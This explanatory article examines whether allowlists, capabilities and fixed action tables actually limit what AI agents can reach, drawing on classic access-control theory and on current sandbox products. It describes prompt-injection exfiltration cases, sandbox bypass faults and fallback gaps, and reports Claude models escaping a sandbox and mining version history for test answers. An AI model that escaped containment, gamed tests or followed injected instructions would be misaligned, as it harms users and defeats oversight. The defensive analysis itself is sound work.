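# Does a Fixed List of Permitted Resources Limit What an AI Agent Can Reach?

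## What do allowlists, capabilities and fixed lookup tables do?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading files, fetching web pages, sending messages or running code. Developers often confine an agent to a closed set of resources, usually with an allowlist, which is a list of permitted resources or actions. Software refuses anything not on the list. Capabilities also limit access. A capability, in the computer security sense, is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. A fixed lookup table is more restrictive still, because the agent can only choose from a closed set of entries and cannot write its own addresses or arguments.

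For example, an office agent at a small software firm might read one project folder and be allowed to contact three internet hosts: its language model provider's API (programming interface), a code host where the firm keeps its programs, and a package mirror (a server with copies of public software libraries). It has tools to read files, fetch pages and send messages.

### From request to action

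A language model only produces output, and other software has to carry out any action it requests. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own" and describes the steps. The developer tells the model which tools exist and what arguments each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues from there and may make another request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle.

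A model's request is data until a program acts on it, so the program can check it first. The sample routine in OpenAI's guide recognises two function names, one for the weather and one for sending email, and raises an error for any other name. This two-entry allowlist limits which functions can run but not who receives the email or what it says, because the routine takes the recipient and text straight from the model's request.

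Triton AI's *Tool calling*, a developer guide from the University of California San Diego, warns that the model does not authorize an action, and tells developers to check every argument and the user's permission before they run a function. Checking each action together with its argument values is called per-call authorization. The guide also recommends asking the user to approve anything that changes data or sends information. This is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because users may approve prompts without reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew.

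Where a request can be checked depends on who runs the tool. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, usually before the developer's application receives any record of the request. In those cases, a check inside the application comes too late, so Anthropic has to enforce any limit.

### One request under each mechanism

Suppose an employee asks the office agent whether the latest version of the firm's billing program fixed a certain bug. The answer is in the release notes on the code host.

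With an allowlist, the model writes a fetch request containing a full web address. The software extracts the host name, fetches the page if that name is one of the three permitted, and otherwise refuses. If L is the list, the software runs a request r only when name(r) ∈ L. What the agent can reach therefore depends on which part of the request the software treats as the name. Here it checks only the host name and ignores the rest of the address, which identifies whose page it is, so the agent could also fetch a stranger's page from the same code host.

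With a capability, the developer gives the agent a reference to one repository, the store of code and notes for the billing program, and attaches the right to read. The model then requests something like "read the release notes through this reference", and the software runs the request only if the agent holds the reference c and the action belongs to rights(c). The agent can't reach a stranger's repository by this route because it holds no reference to it, and writing out the repository's address does not create one. Since a model can output any string, the surrounding software has to make references unforgeable. A guessable string would not meet the definition of a capability.

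With a fixed lookup table, the model chooses from numbered actions that the developer defined in advance. Entry 1 fetches the release notes of the billing program, entry 2 fetches its list of open bugs, and entry 3 fetches the result of the last test run. When the model outputs "1", the software runs entry 1. The software refuses any output that isn't the number of an entry. The model writes no part of any address, but the agent can't fetch a page that the developer didn't include in the table.

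Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this design the action-selector pattern and compare it to a "switch" statement, which picks one of several prepared branches in a program. Their example is a customer-service chatbot that can retrieve a link to the customer's last order or refer the customer to the password or payment settings. The pattern allows templates, in which the model fills in placeholders, and if a placeholder accepts free text, there can be more possible actions than entries in the list. The pattern also prevents the results of actions from returning to the agent. The office agent must read the release notes to answer, so it would be limited to a fixed set of choices but would lack this second protection.

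Developers can also put a fixed list of values inside an ordinary tool. In OpenAI's system, they can restrict an argument to listed values, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, and turn on a strict mode that makes the model's calls follow the stated format. OpenAI's guide also advises them not to ask the model for arguments the application already knows. For example, if an earlier menu selection has set the order number, the refund function should not take one from the model.

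### Where the ideas come from

In the 1960s, large computers began to run many people's programs at once, and the system had to keep each program out of the others' data. *Early Capability Architectures*, a historical account, credits Dennis and Van Horn of MIT with introducing the word "capability" in 1966, although some earlier machines had similar ways of addressing memory. Dennis and Van Horn described a hypothetical supervisor, the program that controls such a shared computer. Each computation under it worked from a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object and stated the permitted uses, such as reading or writing, and a program referred to the entry by its position in the list. A capability list is thus a kind of table, but its entries hold resources with rights attached, while those of a fixed lookup table hold complete actions. Entries in a capability list can also be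 added or removed while the program runs.

Nine years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) described protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard. The guard can check a list of authorized users, as a shop clerk checks a list of credit customers, or accept tickets, as a lock accepts any matching key. Capabilities are tickets in this sense. An agent's allowlist is a list too, but it usually belongs to the agent and names the objects the agent may reach, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's list belongs to an object and names its authorized users. The office agent's list is of the first kind, and its guard stands at the agent's own exit. The list works without the code host's involvement, and the host will treat the agent's requests like anyone else's.

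The same paper gives eight design principles, three of which bear directly on closed sets. Least privilege means that every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. The office agent should therefore have access to one project folder, not the whole disk. The principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder add that it minimizes interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended or improper uses of privilege less likely.

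Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives a hypothetical example of this problem, in which a customer-support agent relies on stored authorization decisions. After an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component in the system, the agent can invoke sensitive account functions that should have needed a fresh check on each request.

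Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. An allowlist follows this principle, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes allowlisting as a "default deny all or allow by exception" policy. NIST defines a blocklist as a documented list of specific elements that a policy blocks, so everything else passes. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer default denial because people notice its mistakes sooner. If the firm forgets to put the package mirror on the office agent's allowlist, the next installation fails and somebody complains. If the firm uses a blocklist and forgets a file-sharing site, the agent can send files there for months without disrupting ordinary work.

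The argument covers missing entries but not unneeded ones. A host that someone added for a task last year and never removed is as easy to overlook as a gap in a blocklist. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may reach beyond their intended privileges when allowlists are incomplete or outdated. Under strict default deny, an incomplete list should block too much, so the warning seems to fit outdated lists better. NIST's definition also calls for a clear and timely process for adding exceptions, but it doesn't mention one for removing them.

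### Three sources of risk

Closed sets matter partly because an agent's requests don't always match what its owner wants. Anthropic sorts the security risks by whether they start with the user, the model or an outside attacker.

Careless or malicious users can ask an agent to bypass a check that annoys them or to run a destructive command they do not understand. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a deliberate case, in which a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

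Models can also do harm that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox (an environment that restricts the files, network and processes available to code run by the agent) to complete a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. In its experience, more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding unanticipated routes around restrictions. If that is right, it favours default deny, because a blocklist can include only the routes somebody anticipated.

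The outside attacker can use conventional methods, such as attacking the software that runs the agent, or prompt injection, which is specific to language models. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This can happen because tool results enter the same conversation as the user's words. The office agent could encounter such instructions in a project file or on a fetched page. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, attackers may use prompt injection to run tools without authorization, distort the agent's answers, exhaust its resources, or exfiltrate data, which means moving it to someone who is not entitled to it.

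One event can involve more than one of these sources. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the credentials for a cloud service and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran the prompt. Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic's model-level defences check for departures from what the user intends, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic believes only limits on the environment would have prevented this, by controlling egress (network traffic that leaves the agent's environment) and using a file boundary to keep the credentials out of reach.

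The main reason to put the limit outside the model is that a rule about destinations works the same way whether a request came from a careless user, an attacker or the model itself. Training makes bad requests less likely but doesn't eliminate them, and repeated attempts make them more likely. Anthropic reports that, on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

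### Does the list hold, and does holding it prevent harm?

The list works only if the software refuses every request for a resource outside it, and sometimes the software does not. Anthropic mentions symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. If the software approves a file's path before it follows the link, a link inside a permitted folder can lead out of that folder. The office agent could then read files outside its project folder even though the list was correct. Engineers can test for this kind of fault and fix it.

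An allowlist can fail to prevent harm even when the software enforces it correctly. An outside party reported such a case to Anthropic, which writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to Anthropic's own API. The allowlist included the API because the product cannot function without it.

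The list had fixed the agent's permission (what it may access directly), but the harm came through its authority, which covers every effect it can cause directly or through the resources it may access. A log full of refused requests is some evidence that a list is enforced, but very little evidence of what the permitted requests did. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, may lead to false confidence in the whole system.

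## Does a list bound everything the agent can bring about?

The Cowork case shows a gap between permission and authority that researchers on capability systems described long before language models existed. Miller and Shapiro separated the two in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), adapting Bishop and Snyder's older distinction between formal transfers of rights and transfers that happen in effect.

One example is the password file on a Unix computer. Program A may read the file and may send messages to program B, which has no right to the file. If A sends B copies of the text, B can read its contents even though nobody has changed an access setting. In Miller's version (*Robust Composition*, 2006), A writes whatever text B requests into the file. An administrator who looked up the programs with write access would find A but not B.

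The settings show only what B may do directly. B's authority also depends on how A behaves, which makes it much harder to establish. Miller compares several ways to estimate authority. Current permissions are trivial to check but unsafe to rely on, because they leave out every indirect route. Nobody can generally calculate the exact authority a program will end up with, since that would mean predicting the behaviour of every program along the way, but people can calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it. One such set assumes that programs may do anything the permission rules allow. A tighter set, contained in the first, also uses what is known about how some of the programs behave. An effect missing from either set is therefore outside the program's authority, while an effect in both may or may not be within it.

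### From three destinations to ten

These ideas lead to a definition of authority for an agent with a list. Let L be the set of permitted resources. For each resource x, let D(x) be the further resources that x will act on at the agent's request. The agent's authority A is the smallest set that contains L and also contains D(x) for every x in A. We can build A by starting with L, adding D(x) for each member, and repeating with the new members until a round adds nothing. A equals L only if no permitted resource will act on anything outside L at the agent's request.

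The result depends on the assumptions about D. If the members work as intended, D(x) contains whatever x's operator built x to act on for a client with the agent's access rights. If an attacker has taken over x, D(x) contains everything x can affect with its own permissions. The two versions correspond roughly to Miller's B and T.

The office agent may contact its model provider's API, the code host and the package mirror. Suppose the firm has chosen some fairly ordinary settings:

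- The firm has switched on the provider's web search, which runs on the provider's servers.
- The agent's software attaches the firm's own key to every request to the code host and strips out any other. The key allows changes to all the firm's repositories.
- When a change to the billing program arrives, the code host emails everyone who follows the program and starts a build machine, which turns the code into a finished version.
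- The build machine can contact only the mirror and the firm's download server, where customers get new versions.
- The mirror fetches any library it lacks from the public registry.

| Permitted destination | Added if everything works as intended | Added if an attacker has taken the destination over |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's API | Any customer account whose key accompanies a request; the search service and, through it, public web pages | Other customers' stored files; any address the provider's servers can contact |
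| Code host | Followers' mailboxes; the build machine and, through it, the download server | Other customers' repositories and stored keys; any address the host's servers can contact |
| Package mirror | The public registry | Every computer that installs software from the mirror |

In the first version, the three entries grow to eight in the first round and ten in the second. The process stops there if customers install updates to the billing program by hand. If the program updates itself, a third round adds the customers' computers. Including a resource doesn't mean the agent fully controls it. For example, the agent can cause an email to reach a follower's mailbox but cannot read the mailbox. A more careful version would therefore list pairs of resources and actions.

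The second version contains almost the whole internet, because one captured server with open internet access is enough. This bound is safe but not very useful, since it would lead the firm to reject any list that includes a large hosting company. Miller likewise complains that bounds that ignore behaviour reject many acceptable policies. In practice, the firm has to decide which operators it will rely on and assume the worst about the rest.

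The build machine is a special case because its intended job is to run code that the agent may have written. The two versions of D are nearly the same for this machine, however reliable its operator is. If the firm had given the machine open internet access, even the first version of A would include any address the agent put into the build instructions.

Miller and Shapiro consider only effects that travel through a system's ordinary, visible operations. They leave out covert channels, in which a program signals through something like the timing of its actions.

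### The confused deputy

What a resource does on request also depends on whose rights it uses. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The directory also held the company's billing file and a statistics file, in which the compiler recorded which language features people used. Tymshare had given the compiler the right to write to any file in that directory so that it could record these statistics.

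Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user typed the name of the billing file. The compiler passed this name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds that none of the obvious repairs works well. The compiler could refuse any file in the system directory, but some users may have legitimate access to it and want their output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare eventually added an operation that let a program choose between its own rights and the user's. That solved the compiler's problem, but some applications needed more than two sources of rights. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last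 version Hardy wrote down had fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

The problem arose because the user supplied the name of the file, while the right to write to it came from the compiler's licence. With capabilities, the user would instead give the compiler a reference to the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no reference to it to give. The compiler would hold a separate reference to the statistics file and use it only for statistics.

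Miller and Shapiro show the same contrast with two Unix commands that can copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names as text, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. The command "cat" can do the same job with two files that the user's command shell has already opened. It needs access only to those two files, although ordinary Unix systems still run it with all the user's rights.

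*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that references solve the problem only if the program also keeps track of what each one is for. It compares a careless program to someone who tries every key on the ring until a door opens, which can cause the same confusion even when the keys are distinct.

The office agent's software repeats Tymshare's design by attaching the firm's key to every request to the code host. Suppose the agent reads a web page with a planted instruction to overwrite the firm's payroll repository. The attacker names the repository, the firm's key authorizes the overwrite, and the software allows the request because the host is on the list. If the agent held only a reference to the billing repository, it couldn't overwrite the payroll one. It could still follow a planted instruction to make a harmful change to the billing program, since it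 properly holds that reference. The model also reads the user's words and the attacker's in one conversation, so it may use the reference for something other than its intended purpose.

### Can anyone tell in advance where rights will spread?

So far the example has treated everyone's rights as fixed. In real systems, people and programs constantly create files, share them and withdraw access. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) whether one can predict the rights that result.

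Their model has a finite set R of rights, such as read, write and own. At any moment there is a set S of subjects, which are active things like running programs, and a set O of objects, which includes the subjects as well as things like files. In a table P, the cell P[s, o] holds the rights of subject s over object o. A finite set of commands can change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of basic operations, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, one command checks that a program owns a file and then gives another program the right to read the file.

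The safety question is whether some sequence of commands, run from a given starting table, can put a particular right in a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every protection system. The proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every such machine whether it will.

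The result still allows safety to be decided for some sets of rules. Harrison and colleagues compare it to a result about grammars, the formal rules that define programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can prove that the grammar of a particular language is unambiguous. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take the 1976 paper to mean that nobody can ever decide safety, when it shows only that it is easy to design rules for which nobody can decide it.

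A small system in Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* shows that whether a right can spread depends on the rules. At the start, one user owns one file, and the only rights in the system are own and read. The right to own can spread because anyone may create a new file and then owns it. Nobody can ever gain the right to read, because the only command that grants it requires the giver to have it already, and nobody has it at the start. Tripunitara and Li also found two errors in the 1976 paper, but its undecidability result still holds.

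The take-grant model of Lipton and Snyder uses one simple set of rules, which makes the question easy to answer. It represents subjects and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows between them. If x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y holds. If x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x holds. A third rule lets subjects create new points, and a fourth lets them give up rights.

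When every point is an active program, x can acquire a right over z exactly when some program already holds that right and a chain of take and grant arrows connects that program to x. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, because all the programs in this model cooperate. A computer can search for such chains quickly. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a security textbook, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a 1976 system in which security can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

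A frozen list fixes which hosts the office agent may contact directly, but other parts of the table can still change. If a file in the project folder contains a password, the agent's access to the folder works like a take right, because reading the file gives the agent access to whatever the password opens. If the code host lets the agent invite outsiders to a repository, the agent has something like a grant right.

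A resource can also use its own rights for the agent without handing them over. Harrison and colleagues represent this with an indirect read, in which a command enters the read right in the table and immediately deletes it. The table ends up unchanged, but the right's brief appearance still counts under their definition of safety. A fixed list therefore determines what the agent can reach only if the listed resources neither hand over rights nor use them on the agent's behalf.

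The frozen list still has some effect when this condition fails. A stolen password for an unlisted host is useless to the agent as long as its software refuses to contact that host and no listed resource will use the password there. Without changing the allowlist, the firm can also reduce what each listed resource does on request. It could switch off web search, make the mirror serve only libraries it already has, and replace the code host key with one that can only read the billing repository. Under the first version of the definition, these changes cut the agent's authority from ten members to four: the three listed destinations and any model provider account whose key accompanies a request.

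### Can a capability system confine a program?

One objection to capabilities is that they are a poor way to stop rights from spreading, since a program that holds one can apparently pass it to anyone. Boebert made the best-known version of this objection in 1984, using a military security rule that lets information flow from programs with low clearance to programs with high clearance, but not back down. Under this rule, a program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it.

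Miller, Yee and Shapiro reconstruct his attack, in which every step uses a right that the rules allow. The attack involves a low program, a high program, and a storage area at each level. The low program holds a capability to write to the low area, and it stores a copy of that capability there. The high program may read from the low area, so it picks up the copy. It can then read secrets from the high area and write them to the low one, where the low program can read them.

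Miller and colleagues accept the steps but reject the assumption that a program can store a capability wherever it can store data. In most capability systems, including the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS, the core of the system keeps capabilities and data apart, so the right to read data does not include the right to read capabilities. If programs may exchange only data across levels, the high program cannot pick up the copy. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof that any capability system with separate controls on transferring data and transferring capabilities can enforce Boebert's rule. More generally, a program in these systems can pass a capability to another program only if it already holds a reference to that program, so two groups of programs with no reference connecting them cannot exchange capabilities.

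Miller and Shapiro answer Boebert with a small program placed between the levels. It gives the low program a writing end and the high program a reading end, and it passes on only whole numbers. Its code shows that it won't pass a capability, which an analysis of the permissions alone can't establish. They also quote Boebert, who in 2003 called his paper "no more than an offhand remark" and pointed to later work by Kain and Landwehr. According to Miller and Shapiro, that work relies on Boebert's paper for the claim.

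The critics of capabilities are right about systems that can't tell capabilities from data. Miller and colleagues agree that Boebert's attack succeeds against such systems. A system may be unable to tell the two apart when a capability is only a secret string of bits. In his thesis, Miller concludes that nothing can prevent the attack between separate machines that do not trust one another, because they can exchange only bits and so one can always send another its secret keys. The exception is a machine that recognises its clients by something other than a secret, such as the physical wire a message arrives on, because a client can't pass on the ability to send along that wire in a message.

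This matters for agents because the keys to online services are usually strings, which language models can read and write. If the firm's software puts the code host key into the model's conversation, the agent can copy it into any message it is allowed to send. The firm can prevent this by keeping the key in the surrounding software and giving the model only a label for it. Inside the firm's own system, that comes close to the separation KeyKOS and EROS enforce.

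The firm has no such control over the code host. Miller compares confinement to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer one doesn't trust. The buyer can see that no wires leave the calculator, so it is safe to enter financial data. If the manufacturer offers the same calculator on a website, the buyer can't see what it is connected to. An agent in a sandbox with an empty allowlist is like the pocket calculator. Each host the firm adds is like the website, and the firm has to rely on the host's operator for what happens there.

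## How are lists written and enforced in current agent products?

The firm has to rely on the operator of every host it lists, so it has good reason to permit as little of each host as possible. How little it can permit depends on where the software checks a request against the list. A web request contains a host name, a path (the rest of the address), a method (whether to fetch, send or delete something) and headers, which often include the key that identifies an account. Most checkpoints can read only some of these parts.

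### Where the check happens

Suppose the office agent runs the test script for the billing program. The model asks for one tool, the command shell, and gives it one command. The script then starts other programs, one of which downloads a library from the package mirror. Software could check what happens at five places:

| Checkpoint | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool menu | The tool's name, the arguments the model wrote and the user's role | What a program does once it has started |
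| Operating-system sandbox | The files and network connections that a program tries to open | What a request inside a permitted connection asks for |
| Name resolution | The host name that a program looks up | Path, method, account and content |
| Network proxy without decryption | The host name that a program supplies | Path, method, account and content of encrypted requests |
| Proxy that decrypts traffic | Host name, path, method, headers and content | What the destination does with the request |

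*Agent tool governance*, from GitLab, which runs a platform where companies store and build software, describes a design for controlling which tools an agent can use. The system sorts tools into those that read, write or delete. Before each call, it looks up the rule for the user's role and the tool's category. An owner can choose to always allow a tool, always require a person's approval, or always deny it. The agent can't see tools that the owner has denied.

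Permitting tools by name suits those with a narrow job, such as posting a comment. The shell is a single tool that can start almost any program, so permitting it by name would allow downloads and much else. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, permission rules can also match the text of a command. *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes that these rules still apply before the command runs, and that a command may do more than its name suggests.

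The operating system can limit what running programs do. Claude Code does this with an isolation feature built into macOS and, on Linux, a tool called bubblewrap. The limits cover every program that a sandboxed command starts. By default, these programs can write only inside the working directory, but they can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold cloud credentials, unless someone denies access to those files.

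According to Anthropic, the sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools run outside it, as do hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and MCP servers, which supply extra tools through a shared protocol. The sandbox could therefore restrict the scripts the office agent runs but not its file edits.

Claude Code's sandbox routes network requests to a proxy, a program that forwards only those it accepts. Software could also enforce the list earlier, when a program looks up a host's numerical address through a name server. If the name server didn't return addresses for unlisted hosts, many ordinary connections to them would fail, but a program that already had the address could skip the lookup.

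Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections based on the host name that the program supplies, and it does not decrypt the traffic. It would permit the download from the mirror and refuse one from an unlisted site, but it couldn't distinguish the firm's release notes from a stranger's page on the same code host.

A proxy has to decrypt the request to see the difference, and it can do this only if programs in the sandbox trust a certificate that the proxy controls. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells sandboxes to businesses that run agents. According to its *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*, it creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps the authority's private key in a process outside the agent's code.

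Developers can write handlers, short programs that receive a sandbox's outgoing requests. A sample handler in Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) passes on requests that use the fetch method and refuses all others. Another adds a key to requests for one private code host after they leave the sandbox, so the agent can use the key there without seeing it.

GitHub, a code host, offers a firewall for agentic workflows, which are automated jobs run by an agent. The firewall normally checks domains. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, a workflow's author can also turn on decryption and list permitted address patterns. The office firm could keep the agent away from the stranger's page by listing a pattern that covers only the firm's own part of GitHub.

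A list that restricts the host and path may still not restrict which account a request uses. In the Cowork case, an attacker's key gave access to an account on an API that the list had to permit. Anthropic responded with a proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the session token issued to Cowork's virtual machine (a simulated computer that contains the agent's code). The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

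Some checks are also specific to one service. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, Anthropic sends its GitHub traffic through a dedicated proxy that limits API requests to the repositories attached to the session. The proxy blocks the agent from deleting branches (separate lines of changes) but doesn't limit which branches it may update. It also rejects requests in GraphQL, a query language whose queries normally all go to one address, perhaps because that address doesn't show which repository a query concerns. The agent can still get files from other public repositories through a different GitHub domain, which is on Anthropic's default list.

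### What each product permits at the start

The products differ as much in their defaults as in their checks. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the cloud and desktop versions of Cowork. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* covers flows, GitLab's name for tasks that agents carry out on a server.

| Product | Destinations at the start | Who may add more | If the sandbox cannot start |
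|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a user's computer | None | The user, when asked or through settings, unless an administrator locks the list | Commands run unsandboxed after a warning, unless a setting prevents it |
| Claude Code in the cloud | More than 100 entries, including code hosts, package registries and cloud storage | Each user for a personal environment, an Owner for a shared one | No session, since the agent runs inside the virtual machine |
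| Claude Cowork for Enterprise customers | None | The organisation's administrators | On a local computer, file and web tools continue but code execution stops |
| GitHub's agentic workflows | Certificate services, JSON schemas, Ubuntu, common package mirrors and Microsoft sources | The workflow's author | Not stated |
| GitLab's flows | Two names for local machines, the customer's GitLab site and GitLab's workflow service | Administrators, and project maintainers unless an administrator forbids it | The flow runs unsandboxed after a warning, unless an administrator requires the sandbox |
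| Cloudflare's Sandboxes | Deny-by-default only after the developer sets a list | The developer, even while the sandbox is running | Not stated |

Claude's code execution in chat follows the same network setting as Cowork, so Enterprise customers start with no network access there either.

Traffic can sometimes leave even when an entry in this table is empty. In Claude Code's cloud version, GitHub traffic goes through a dedicated proxy, and requests to connectors (links to outside services) go through Anthropic's servers. The environment's allowlist doesn't cover either route, so an administrator who turned off general network access would still have to review both.

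Products also differ in how they treat an empty list. In GitHub's system, a workflow with no network setting gets the default domains, while an explicitly empty setting blocks everything. *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the manual for the data company Snowflake's coding agent, defines an empty list of domains as permission to reach all of them. Copying an empty list from GitHub's system to Snowflake's could therefore give an agent access to every domain when the list was meant to block them all.

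Some products deliberately leave the destination open. The Personal tier of NVIDIA's agent sandbox lets an agent connect to any host outside some blocked address ranges, using the two network ports normally used for web traffic. It doesn't check the path, method or content of requests, and NVIDIA warns that an agent could send workspace data or visible credentials to an arbitrary service without asking anyone.

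### When the sandbox does not start

GitLab enforces its default list through a sandbox, which it applies only when the container image (the packaged system in which a flow runs) includes the necessary software and the server grants enough privileges. If either condition fails, the flow normally runs without the network policy and can reach anything its server can reach, though GitLab writes a warning in the job's log.

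An administrator can require the sandbox, in which case a job fails rather than running without it. However, GitLab checks only that a command with the right name is present, and a project that supplies its own image or setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab says the requirement can't guarantee isolation in such a project and recommends a firewall around the server for jobs that run without the sandbox.

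Claude Code likewise warns the user and continues without a sandbox when a required component is missing or the system doesn't support sandboxing, though an organisation can make it refuse to start instead. Even when the sandbox works, Claude may retry a failed command outside it. This requires the user's approval unless a permission rule already allows the command. Administrators can turn off these retries.

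Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people quickly notice mistakes in fail-safe designs. These defaults lose that advantage, because when an agent continues without its sandbox, ordinary tasks still succeed and the warning may be the only sign that the sandbox is missing.

The companies have a practical reason for these fallbacks, because a fault in the sandbox can cause a strict rule to stop harmless work. In June 2026, for example, new and uncustomised GitLab projects could not start agent workflows while the sandbox was active. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) traces the problem to a configuration change that needed a type of connection the sandbox's proxy did not support.

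Anthropic first ran Cowork's entire agent inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, so Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed. It later moved the agent's main program outside and left code execution inside. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still help the user diagnose the problem, but shell commands have to wait until the virtual machine recovers. The file and web tools, which remain available during a failure, use a separate permission system.

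### How a short list grows

A wildcard lets one entry cover many hosts. The default list for Claude Code in the cloud includes every subdomain of several large cloud providers' domains. GitLab's optional list of recommended domains has more than 100 entries and includes all subdomains of one of Amazon's storage domains. If a provider gives each customer a subdomain, anyone can open an account and receive a name that the wildcard already permits, so the set of reachable hosts grows without any change to the list.

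On GitHub, listing a domain also permits its subdomains. GitHub offers bundles of domains, such as one for Python, and recommends them over listing domains individually. With a bundle, authors don't have to find out which hosts an installer needs, but they may approve hosts they have never looked at. They can still block particular domains within a bundle.

Lists also widen when several people can add to them. In GitLab's flexible mode, the software adds a project's domains to the administrator's list. In strict mode, it ignores the project's additions but still accepts further restrictions. GitLab keeps the project settings in a repository file and warns that a change to the file affects more people than the user who made it. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* lists branch protection and merge approval as safeguards. A flow can also write to its working directory,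 so if the settings file is there, the agent could propose a longer list for later runs.

Claude Code combines lists from different settings in a similar way. An administrator can restrict domains to the company's own entries, but can't stop developers from adding to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. The sandbox prevents shell commands running inside it from editing Claude Code's settings files, so they can't loosen their own limits that way.

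Other settings widen access without adding a domain to the list. In Claude Code's cloud version, users can store a key that Anthropic adds to requests for a named host, which keeps the key away from the agent. With a few exceptions, storing the key also makes that host reachable, whatever the environment's network level. On a local machine, access to a socket (a connection point for another program) can let the agent do whatever that program can do. Anthropic warns that permitting the socket for Docker, a container program, effectively grants access to the whole machine.

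Repeated approvals can widen a list more gradually. Claude Code originally asked permission for writes, shell commands and network access. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, and within weeks they were paying less attention to them. Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox, where most commands run without interruption, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

Both figures come from Anthropic's own measurements, and neither measures how often users prevented harm. The 93% probably includes many harmless requests, and Anthropic does not say how many dangerous ones users refused. The 84% is a reduction in interruptions, which could leave users more attention for the remaining prompts or encourage them to supervise less.

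Some of the remaining prompts have lasting effects because when a user approves a new domain, Claude Code adds it to the allowed list for future commands. Anthropic doesn't report a separate approval rate for domain requests, but if users approved them at the same 93% rate, 40 requests would add about 37 hosts. The office agent's short list could grow to include every domain its users had ever approved.

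GitLab lets administrators decide whether users may approve a tool once for a whole session. Its command-line agent approves tool calls automatically in headless mode, which runs without an interactive screen. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* recommends using that mode in a controlled sandbox.

PromptArmor, a security company, shows separate settings for Claude's chat product, the local and cloud versions of Claude Code, and the local and cloud versions of OpenAI's Codex. A firm that uses several of these has to maintain several lists, so removing an unneeded host can take more than one edit. Cloudflare's approach helps when an agent needs access only briefly, because a developer can open the network while the agent installs software and close it before the main task begins.

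### Faults in the check

Some failures come from mistakes in the enforcement software, which developers can repair:

- Anthropic's sandbox software failed to enforce network limits when a policy contained no permitted domains, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms.
- Claude Code's filter and the operating system interpreted the same host name differently, which allowed connections to unapproved hosts, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*.
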